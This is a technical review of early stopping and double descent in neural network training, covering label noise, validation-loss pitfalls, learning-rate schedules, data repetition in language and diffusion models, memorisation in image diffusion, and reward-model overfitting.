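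Nakkiran and colleagues proposed that longer training increases a network's effective complexity, the number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. On this view, the test error peaks when that number is close to the size of the training set. Heckel and Yilmaz (2021), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, give a different explanation that does not involve interpolation. In least-squares regression, the excess risk is a sum of terms, one per feature, and each term follows a U-shaped curve over training. If gradient descent learns some features much faster than others, the sum can have two minima.

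Suppose a model trains on 100 examples with two features. The fast feature has eigenvalue 1 and contributes 0.01 to the variance of the target. The slow one has eigenvalue 0.001 and contributes 0.02. Summing the formula for one direction over both features gives the following excess risks.

| Noise variance | First minimum | Peak | Second minimum | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0219 | 0.0223 | 0.0047 | 0.0050 |
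| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0297 | 0.0167 | 0.0200 |
| 4 | 0.0280 | 0.0597 | 0.0533 | 0.0800 |

With a noise variance of 1, the error reaches its first minimum at time 0.7, when GD has fitted half of the fast feature. By time 6, GD has also fitted nearly all the noise in that direction but has learned less than 1% of the slow feature. Learning the slow feature then lowers the error until about time 1,100. But the error doesn't fall below its first minimum until time 150, more than 200 times as late, and almost any patience rule would have ended training by then.

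The noise level determines whether stopping at the first minimum is a mistake. With a noise variance of 0.25, the bump is barely visible, but a rule that stops at the first minimum ends up with more than four times the lowest possible excess risk. With a variance of 4, the first minimum is the better one, so continuing through the second descent doesn't help.

Heckel and Yilmaz remedy this by changing the step sizes so that all the curves reach their minima together. In the example with a noise variance of 1, GD would need a step size about 1,600 times larger for the slow feature. The excess risk at the common minimum would be 0.0117, lower than at either minimum of the original curve.

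Deep networks can have a separate step size for each layer, though not for each feature. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, Heckel and Yilmaz found that the last layer of a five-layer convolutional network learned faster than the convolutional layers. Reducing its step size removed the double descent and lowered the minimum test error. For a ResNet-18, they cut the step size of the last layer and the last two residual blocks from 0.1 to 0.0001 after a few epochs. This also removed the double descent. They have no theorem for either network, and the right step sizes differed between the two, so a user would have to tune them.

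### Later evidence on the second descent

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, measured how much label noise it takes to produce a second descent in test error. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% random labels, ten times per setting. In the wider networks, the second descent appeared at about 2.5% noise. At the standard width, error was lowest at the end of training when noise was 2.5% to 5%, but lowest at the first minimum when noise was 10%. The two-feature example shows the same pattern.

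The noise thresholds don't carry over from one setup to another. Nakkiran and colleagues found a case with 10% noise in which training to the end was better than stopping early, and *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) reports the same for CIFAR-100 with 10% noise. In Stephenson and Lee's experiments, the range in which training to the end was best extended to 7.5% noise when they made the network about 1.4 times as wide. Knowing the noise level therefore isn't enough to tell whether the early or late minimum will be lower.

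Stephenson and Lee also found a remedy that doesn't require waiting for the second descent. At each checkpoint, they kept the earlier layers and replaced the last layer's weights with values from an approximate formula for the fully trained weights. The double descent disappeared at every noise level from 0 to 40%, and with noisy labels the test error was lower than under standard training. Much of the temporary rise in test error therefore seems to come from the last layer.

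The features may get worse as well. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) fitted a new linear classifier to a network's last hidden layer at many points in training. While the network's test accuracy was falling, the new classifier's accuracy stayed level, above the network's own. But the classes became harder to separate after random projections to fewer dimensions, a sign that the features had become less robust. Neither the double descent nor these changes appeared without label noise.

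A second descent can also take a very long time to begin. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. In the largest network, which had six hidden layers, the test loss rose from about epoch 100 to epoch 7,000 before it began to fall. Two smaller networks showed no second descent in a million epochs, although they fitted the wrong labels equally well. In the later layers of the largest network, correctly and incorrectly labelled images of the same class produced increasingly different activations. One of the smaller networks separated them to a similar degree, so this separation can't fully explain the second descent.

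If compute allows, the safest test is one pilot run that continues well past the point where the network fits its training labels, with checkpoints saved throughout. If the validation error falls a second time, later runs can stop at whichever minimum is lower, or the practitioner can try refitting the last layer. The error may also show no late rise, as in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's large, deep networks, which were trained with a fifth of the images randomly labelled.

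### Systematic labelling mistakes

Early stopping relies on a model learning shared patterns before it fits individual errors in the targets. If many of those errors follow the same pattern, the model can learn them early too.

Suppose half of the photographs show cats, and a fifth of the cats are outdoors. Annotators label 80% of the outdoor cats "dog" and make no other mistakes, so 8% of all labels are wrong. If a classifier always identifies the animal correctly, its output differs from 8% of the labels. If it classifies every outdoor cat as a dog, its output differs from only 2% of the labels, but it is wrong on 10% of the photographs. If the validation labels come from the same annotators, the validation error can fall smoothly towards 2%, with nothing unusual in the curves, while the model learns to treat a lawn as evidence of a dog.

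The same problem affects numerical targets. If a thermometer reads half a degree too high in both the training and validation data, a model that reproduces the offset gets the best validation score at any stopping time.

Human labelling mistakes follow patterns. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) had three online workers label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and on average 17.7% of the individual labels were wrong. If the mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the other nine classes, a majority vote (with ties broken at random) would be wrong for 6.0% of the images. If they were independent but all mistakes on an image went to the same wrong class, the figure would be 8.3%. The actual figure was 9.0%, so some images must mislead annotators much more often than others. Extra votes from the same kind of annotator therefore remove fewer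 of these mistakes than they would if the mistakes were independent.

Wei and colleagues collected one label per image for CIFAR-100, and 40.2% of the labels were wrong. Most classes had only a few common wrong labels, and annotators mistook about 20% of the snakes and worms for each other. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most frequent label was a wrong one. If every pine tree were equally likely to get that wrong label, the best predictor of the labels would never predict "pine tree".

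Studies disagree on how networks learn such mistakes. Wei and colleagues report that networks memorised human mistakes more easily than synthetic ones. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) measured how much more likely a network is to predict an image's label if that image was in its training set. A low score can mean that the network learned the label from other images. Low scores were more common among wrong synthetic labels than among wrong human ones, contrary to what the researchers expected. But a score is also low when the network fails to match the label even after training on the image. Networks could predict few of the wrong synthetic labels without training on those images, so many of the low scores for these labels probably reflect this failure. The result is therefore compatible with networks learning some human mistakes as patterns.

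Validation on noisy labels often still works. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* monitored accuracy on such labels with six loss functions and found near-optimal stopping on standard image datasets, even when some classes were mislabelled more often than others. This goes beyond what its theory guarantees, probably because in most benchmarks the true class remains the most common label for every kind of image, a condition the outdoor cats violate.

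A small relabelled sample can expose a large systematic error. Among 300 randomly chosen photographs from the example, about 24 would have wrong labels, all of them photographs of outdoor cats. The practitioner could then correct that group's labels, which helps more than any change to the stopping time. No checkpoint is good if the model has already learned the mistake by the time it recognises cats and dogs.

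### Validation loss that rises while the model improves

Many training scripts for classifiers stop when the validation log loss stops falling. This loss can rise even as the classifier makes fewer mistakes, because the classifier grows more confident, which increases the loss on the remaining mistakes.

| Checkpoint | Error rate | Probability of the true class when right | Probability of the true class when wrong | Log loss |
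|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Later | 8% | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.56 |

The later checkpoint in this two-class example makes a fifth fewer mistakes, but a rule based on the loss would reject it.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate at epoch 250. The test loss and test error both dropped immediately. The loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error fell further, from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have given up those two percentage points of accuracy.

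The disagreement can be much larger when the loss is only a rough proxy for quality. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people as the first stage in building InstructGPT. The validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but they trained for 16 because more epochs improved both the scores from a model of human preferences and the ratings from people. The loss penalises a model for giving low probability to the exact wording of one reference answer, even if the model would write an equally good answer in other words.

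Despite these cases, the loss remains relevant when the predicted probabilities matter. Plotting it alongside the error rate and the loss after temperature scaling shows whether the model is getting worse at telling the classes apart or merely becoming overconfident. For generated text, the validation loss can't establish which checkpoint writes best, so people or a separate evaluation have to compare a few.

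### Checkpoints from an unfinished schedule

Most training runs follow a learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the step size over a planned number of steps. If a stopping rule ends the run halfway through, the checkpoint still contains random error that the later, smaller steps would have averaged out.

Estimating a constant temperature by SGD shows the size of the effect. The readings have a noise variance of 4, each step uses one reading, and the step size falls linearly from 0.1 to zero.

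| Planned readings | Readings used | Final step size | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.018 |

After 500 readings, the run planned for 1,000 has four times the error of the run planned to end at 500. Once both runs have finished, the longer one has only about 30% less error than the shorter one. A user who looked only at the longer run would wrongly attribute an almost sixfold drop in error to the second 500 readings.

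In an overparametrised network, interpolation would also remove this random error, but early stopping is meant to end training before that point.

The problem appears in a validation curve as a jagged plateau followed by a sharp drop when the step size shrinks, like the one at epoch 250 in the CIFAR-100 run. A patience rule can end training on the plateau. Hoffmann and colleagues found that leaving a schedule unfinished hurt the language models in the experiments behind Chinchilla. Their step size followed a cosine curve, and the final model was clearly worse when the schedule was more than about 25% longer than the run.

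The simplest remedy is to use the interrupted run only to find a promising training length, then train again with a schedule that ends there. An alternative that takes less compute is to keep the step size constant and decay it briefly from each promising checkpoint. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained with a constant step size and a final decay performed about as well as those trained with a full cosine schedule. One long run can therefore produce several finished models with different training lengths.

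With noisy labels, these models should be compared by their validation error after the learning-rate decay. Training continues to fit the training set during the decay, so a decay that starts at the best checkpoint may end after the best stopping time. Starting some decays earlier guards against this. Completing the schedule doesn't rule out double descent, since Nakkiran and colleagues observed it under several schedules.

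## Language and diffusion models trained on repeated data

A language model is trained to predict the next word, which the preceding text rarely determines. After "She put the book on the", the next word could be "table", "shelf" or "floor", but the training text contains only one of them. In a single pass all the text is new, but when training repeats it, the model can also learn which word happened to follow each passage. This matters more as new text runs short. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used for training grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%.

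### The best number of epochs

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, tested how long repetition helps by training language models on small fixed samples of FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web text. They used a constant learning rate and no weight decay. A model with 85 million weights, excluding token embeddings, reached its lowest validation loss after roughly 14 epochs on 10 million tokens and 9 epochs on 100 million. After that, the validation loss rose while the training loss kept falling.

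Model size had a larger effect. On 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 21 for the smallest model (11 million weights) to 6 for the largest (680 million). The larger models generally still reached a lower validation loss. An epoch count tuned on a small model would therefore make a much larger one overfit. Most of these figures come from a single run per configuration.

### Overfitting without noisy targets

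Yang and colleagues show that the same late rise in validation loss can occur when the targets contain no noise, so the unpredictability of text need not be its cause. In their theory, a linear model has $N$ trainable weights, each attached to a random combination of the underlying features, and trains on $n$ examples. The underlying features determine the target exactly. If $N = n$, the expected test error of gradient flow still grows late in training, in proportion to the square root of training time.

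A likely explanation is that $N$ random combinations cannot represent the whole target, and the missing part acts like noise, as it did for Shen and colleagues' models with too few features. When $N = n$, fitting the missing part also takes very large weights, as in the linear regression with only slightly more directions than examples. According to the theory, this growth eventually stops if the ratio of weights to examples stays fixed at any value other than 1.

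A rising validation curve is therefore a reason to stop training, but noisy targets may not be the cause of the rise. The theory assumes fixed features and squared loss, so it can't be used to determine how much of the rise on FineWeb comes from unpredictable words. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because cleaner targets would not help with overfitting that comes from the model's own random features.

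### A penalty for repeated tokens

Lovelace and colleagues add the cost of repetition to the Chinchilla scaling law. Let $N$ be the number of parameters, $U$ the number of unique tokens and $R$ the number of repeats after the first pass. The predicted validation loss is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{[U(1+R)]^\beta} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U},$$

where $E$ is again the loss floor. Repeated tokens reduce the third term as if they were new, but they also add to the penalty in the fourth. The penalty is larger for big models and small datasets.

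The loss-minimising number of epochs, $m = 1 + R$, follows from setting the derivative with respect to $R$ to zero:

$$\beta B\,U^{-\beta} m^{-\beta-1} = \frac{PN}{U}, \qquad m^* = \left(\frac{\beta B\,U^{1-\beta}}{PN}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the fitted values are $B = 4964$, $\beta = 0.427$ and $P = 0.023$. The best number of epochs is then proportional to $U^{0.40}/N^{0.70}$. For a model with $N = 250$ million parameters trained on $U = 100$ million unique tokens, the best number is 6.4 epochs.

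| Epochs | Loss from too little data | Repetition penalty | Predicted validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 0 | 4.39 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.17 | 3.71 |
| 6.4 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 3.66 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 3.72 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 3.94 |

Stopping anywhere between 4 and 10 epochs gives a loss within about 0.06 nats of the minimum, so a rough estimate of the best stopping point is good enough. Stopping after one epoch leaves the loss much further above the minimum than training for 16 epochs does.

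The fit covers models of up to about a billion parameters and runs of up to 16 epochs. Each run completed its own learning-rate schedule without early stopping, so $m^*$ is a length to plan for, not a point at which to interrupt a longer run. On the runs with repeated data, the law explained 95% of the variation in loss. An earlier law by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) explained 58%, because under it repeated tokens can lose their value but never raise the loss. Lovelace and colleagues also fitted a version with four penalty parameters, in which the penalty grows like $R^{1.675}$. It explained 99% of the variation but moves the best number of epochs in the example only from 6.4 to about 6.9.

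This law predicts more epochs for a larger dataset, whereas Yang and colleagues found slightly fewer in their FineWeb runs. Their batches held about 131,000 tokens, so an epoch on 10 million tokens had only 76 steps, and the model may have needed extra epochs just to take enough steps. They also read the minimum off a single run with a constant learning rate. Until someone reconciles the two results, a pilot run is safer than reusing an epoch count from a different dataset size.

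### Testing the law's recommendations

A scaling law that fits old runs well can still be a poor guide to new ones. Lovelace and colleagues therefore used three laws to decide how to allocate a fixed amount of compute on a fixed set of tokens, then trained the resulting models. The table reports perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token (lower is better). Compute is in floating-point operations, and the new law is the four-parameter version.

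| Unique tokens | Compute | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | $5\times10^{18}$ | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| | | Muennighoff | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| | | Repetition penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | $1\times10^{19}$ | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| | | Muennighoff | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| | | Repetition penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
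| 500 million | $2\times10^{19}$ | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| | | Muennighoff | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| | | Repetition penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The new law always led to a larger model trained for fewer epochs than the older laws did, and that model had the lowest perplexity. On 500 million tokens, doubling the compute worsened the models chosen with either older law, because much of the extra compute went into harmful repetition.

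Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended smaller models trained for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute this recommendation to the constants in the base of the older scaling law, which came from another group's runs. When they refitted these constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, the older law also favoured larger models.

### Strong weight decay

Changing the regularisation can help more than tuning the number of epochs. When Lovelace and colleagues raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, the penalty coefficient $P$ fell by about 70%. In the example with 250 million parameters and 100 million tokens, refitting all the constants raises the best number of epochs from 6.4 to 12.6 and lowers the predicted loss from 3.66 to 3.41.

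Strong weight decay helps only when the data is repeated enough. With a single pass through the data, a decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget. A decay of 3.0 reduced $P$ by a factor of 29 but raised the fitted constant $E$ from 1.84 to 2.79. The best decay therefore increases as the compute budget grows and as data becomes scarcer. On 250 million tokens, strong decay and the usual decay performed similarly at $3\times10^{18}$ operations. At $10^{19}$, the recommended model with strong decay had a perplexity of 20.34, compared with 23.13 for the one with the usual decay.

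Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison with stopping in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. Choosing the best number of epochs with a weight decay of 0.1 gave a validation loss of 3.88, while tuning the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight decay together gave 3.42. Some of the improvement may come from the learning rate, but the first figure already includes the benefit of a well-chosen training length, so stopping at the right time was a poor substitute for tuning the other settings as well.

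### Averaging several models

An ensemble averages the predictions of models trained separately on the same data. If $S$ is the expected squared error of one model and $C$ the expected product of two models' errors on the same input, the expected squared error of an average of $K$ models is

$$C + \frac{S-C}{K}.$$

In the noiseless theory of Yang and colleagues, the late growth in test error comes entirely from $S - C$, the part that differs between models. Averaging shrinks this part, so each model can train for longer before the ensemble's test error rises. In their language model experiments, the best number of epochs also grew with the number of models $K$, roughly as $K^{0.27}$, which means about 45% more epochs for each model in an ensemble of four than for a single model.

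Ensembles also had lower validation loss than single models for the same training budget. On 100 million tokens, the loss of an ensemble of four models with 85 million weights each was 0.16 nats lower than that of one model of twice the width, which has as many weights as the four together. At other sizes, the loss of four models was 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than that of a wider or deeper one. These runs used no weight decay, so part of the advantage could come from overfitting in the large single models.

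Kim and colleagues found that ensembling helped even after they carefully tuned weight decay. They trained on 200 million tokens of web text and extrapolated the loss to models of unlimited size, ensembles with unlimited members, or both.

| Recipe | Estimated best validation loss |
|---|---|
| Tuned epochs and model size, usual weight decay | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
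| Tuned weight decay, unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size and ensemble size | 3.17 |

The best weight decay for the largest single models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. The best number of epochs was 16 for models with 150 and 300 million parameters and 8 for those with 600 million and 1.4 billion. For members of a large ensemble, twice as many epochs and half the weight decay generally worked better. Each member then overfits, but the average improves. A validation rule applied to each member separately would therefore stop training too early.

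They estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result in the last row. They extrapolated this figure from four model sizes and ensembles of at most five models. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the ordinary recipe would with 3.75 times as much data.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model can be trained to achieve most of the ensemble's improvement in loss. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models and trained a new model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained in the ordinary way.

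Ensembling helped when an existing model with 3 billion parameters was trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, but weight decay did not. An ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, slightly more than the 39.2% of one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

### Repetition in diffusion language models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion language model instead learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Because the hidden tokens change from epoch to epoch, the model rarely trains on exactly the same task twice.

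With ordinary settings, diffusion models tolerate much more repetition than autoregressive models. In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained models with 470 million parameters on 32 billion tokens in total, repeating smaller datasets up to 128 times. Autoregressive models began to overfit at about 32 repetitions, whereas the diffusion model showed no overfitting at 128 but learned more slowly. A model trained on both the autoregressive and diffusion objectives learned quickly and did not overfit at 128 repetitions.

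Diffusion models do overfit eventually. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted a scaling law to more than 20,000 runs and found that the best number of epochs grows roughly like $U^{0.39}/N^{0.55}$. For 400 million parameters and 100 million tokens, their law gives 175 epochs, while the law of Lovelace and colleagues gives fewer than five for an autoregressive model. The real gap may be smaller, because Ni and colleagues report that their fit tends to overestimate the best number of epochs.

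Researchers disagree about whether this tolerance of repeated data is a real advantage of diffusion. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* suggests that the tolerance comes from predicting tokens in varied orders and with varied amounts of hidden text.

 The 2026 paper therefore tests which of these variations also protect autoregressive models.

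Two other studies suggest that earlier comparisons regularised the autoregressive models too weakly. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The ordinary autoregressive model's validation loss began to rise after about 28 epochs. When they randomly hid input tokens but kept the autoregressive loss, the rise disappeared and the results nearly matched those of a full diffusion model.

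Other forms of regularisation raised benchmark scores more than diffusion did. The ordinary model averaged 46.8% on six benchmarks and the diffusion model 48.1%. An autoregressive model with a weight decay of 0.5 reached 50.0%, and one with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, reached 51.3%. The ordinary model's benchmark scores kept improving until about epoch 84, long after its validation loss had begun to rise.

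Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. With a weight decay of 0.1, their diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and their autoregressive model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the autoregressive model isn't necessarily better, but strong weight decay removed diffusion's large advantage. Hiding random input tokens as well as using strong weight decay lowered the loss of autoregressive models by a further 0.006 to 0.03 nats, which Xu and colleagues estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data.

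### Image diffusion models that copy their training data

An image diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Each training step takes an image $x$, draws Gaussian noise $\xi$ and mixes the two:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{1-\Delta}\;x + \sqrt{\Delta}\;\xi.$$

The network is trained with squared loss to predict the noise $\xi$ in a noisy image. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps.

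In diffusion models, the training target is noise by design. Different pairs of image and noise can produce the same noisy image, so even the best predictor has a positive error. The network can memorise the training images, but it can't memorise the noise as it would a wrong label, because training draws new noise at every step.

If the network minimises the training loss exactly, it predicts as if the $n$ training images were the only ones in existence. Its implied estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of them:

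$$\hat x = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_{\text{noisy}}-\sqrt{1-\Delta}\;x_i\|^2}{2\Delta}\right).$$

At low noise, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight. Suppose that images have 1,024 pixels, $\Delta = 0.02$, and two training images have a mean squared difference of 0.1 per pixel. For a noisy version of the first image, the weight on the second is then smaller than the weight on the first by a factor of about $e^{2500}$. The exact minimiser therefore behaves like the nearest-neighbour rule and generates copies of training images.

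In practice, diffusion models often avoid memorising their training data because training ends long before they reach the exact minimiser of the training loss. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated picture as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

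With 4 million parameters, the quality of the generated pictures levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Memorisation began after about $300n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of training photographs. With 1,000 photographs, one can therefore stop between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps and get good pictures that are not copies. With 10,000, the upper limit is about 3 million steps. With fewer than about 330 photographs, copying begins before the pictures are good, so no stopping time avoids both problems.

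Widening the network shortened the time to both points by the same factor, so the number of photographs needed hardly depended on network size between 1 and 16 million parameters. The test loss began to rise before copies appeared, so held-out images can be used to warn of copying early.

The number of times the network has seen each image can't fully explain when memorisation begins. The runs with a fixed batch size couldn't show this, because $300n$ steps is the same number of epochs for every $n$. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore also trained with the full training set at every step, so that each step was one epoch. Memorisation still began later for larger training sets, in proportion to $n$.

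In their theory of a network in which only the last layer learns, the delay comes from differences between eigenvalues. The directions that describe the overall distribution of images have large eigenvalues, and the model learns them at a speed that doesn't depend on $n$. It learns the directions that distinguish individual training images at a speed proportional to $1/n$. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the model can't memorise it even with unlimited training.

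The language models of Yang and colleagues followed a similar pattern. Their best stopping time, measured in steps, grew roughly as the number of tokens to the power 0.84, which is close to proportional.

### Reward models and disagreeing labellers

A reward model learns to score a language model's answers from human choices between pairs of answers. These choices are very noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other only 66.9% of the time. If their choices are independent, the lowest possible error rate for predicting a choice is between 21% and 33%, by Cover and Hart's bounds.

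Developers have often trained reward models for a single epoch. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that InstructGPT's reward model quickly overfitted when trained for several epochs, and its validation loss became clearly worse. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on the language model of that name, describes a catastrophic collapse in performance during a second epoch on the same data. The model's developers instead trained the reward model in two stages on different data, with one epoch in the first, and used soft labels to express the strength of each preference.

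Other results show that training for one epoch is not always best. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports no significant fall in accuracy after five epochs, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that eight of its 18 best newly trained reward models had trained for two epochs. Part of the disagreement may come from overconfidence, which affects the validation loss but not the accuracy. Overfitting also depends on the labels. In *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, but the loss kept falling when the researchers gradually replaced the hard labels with softer ones based on the model's own predictions.
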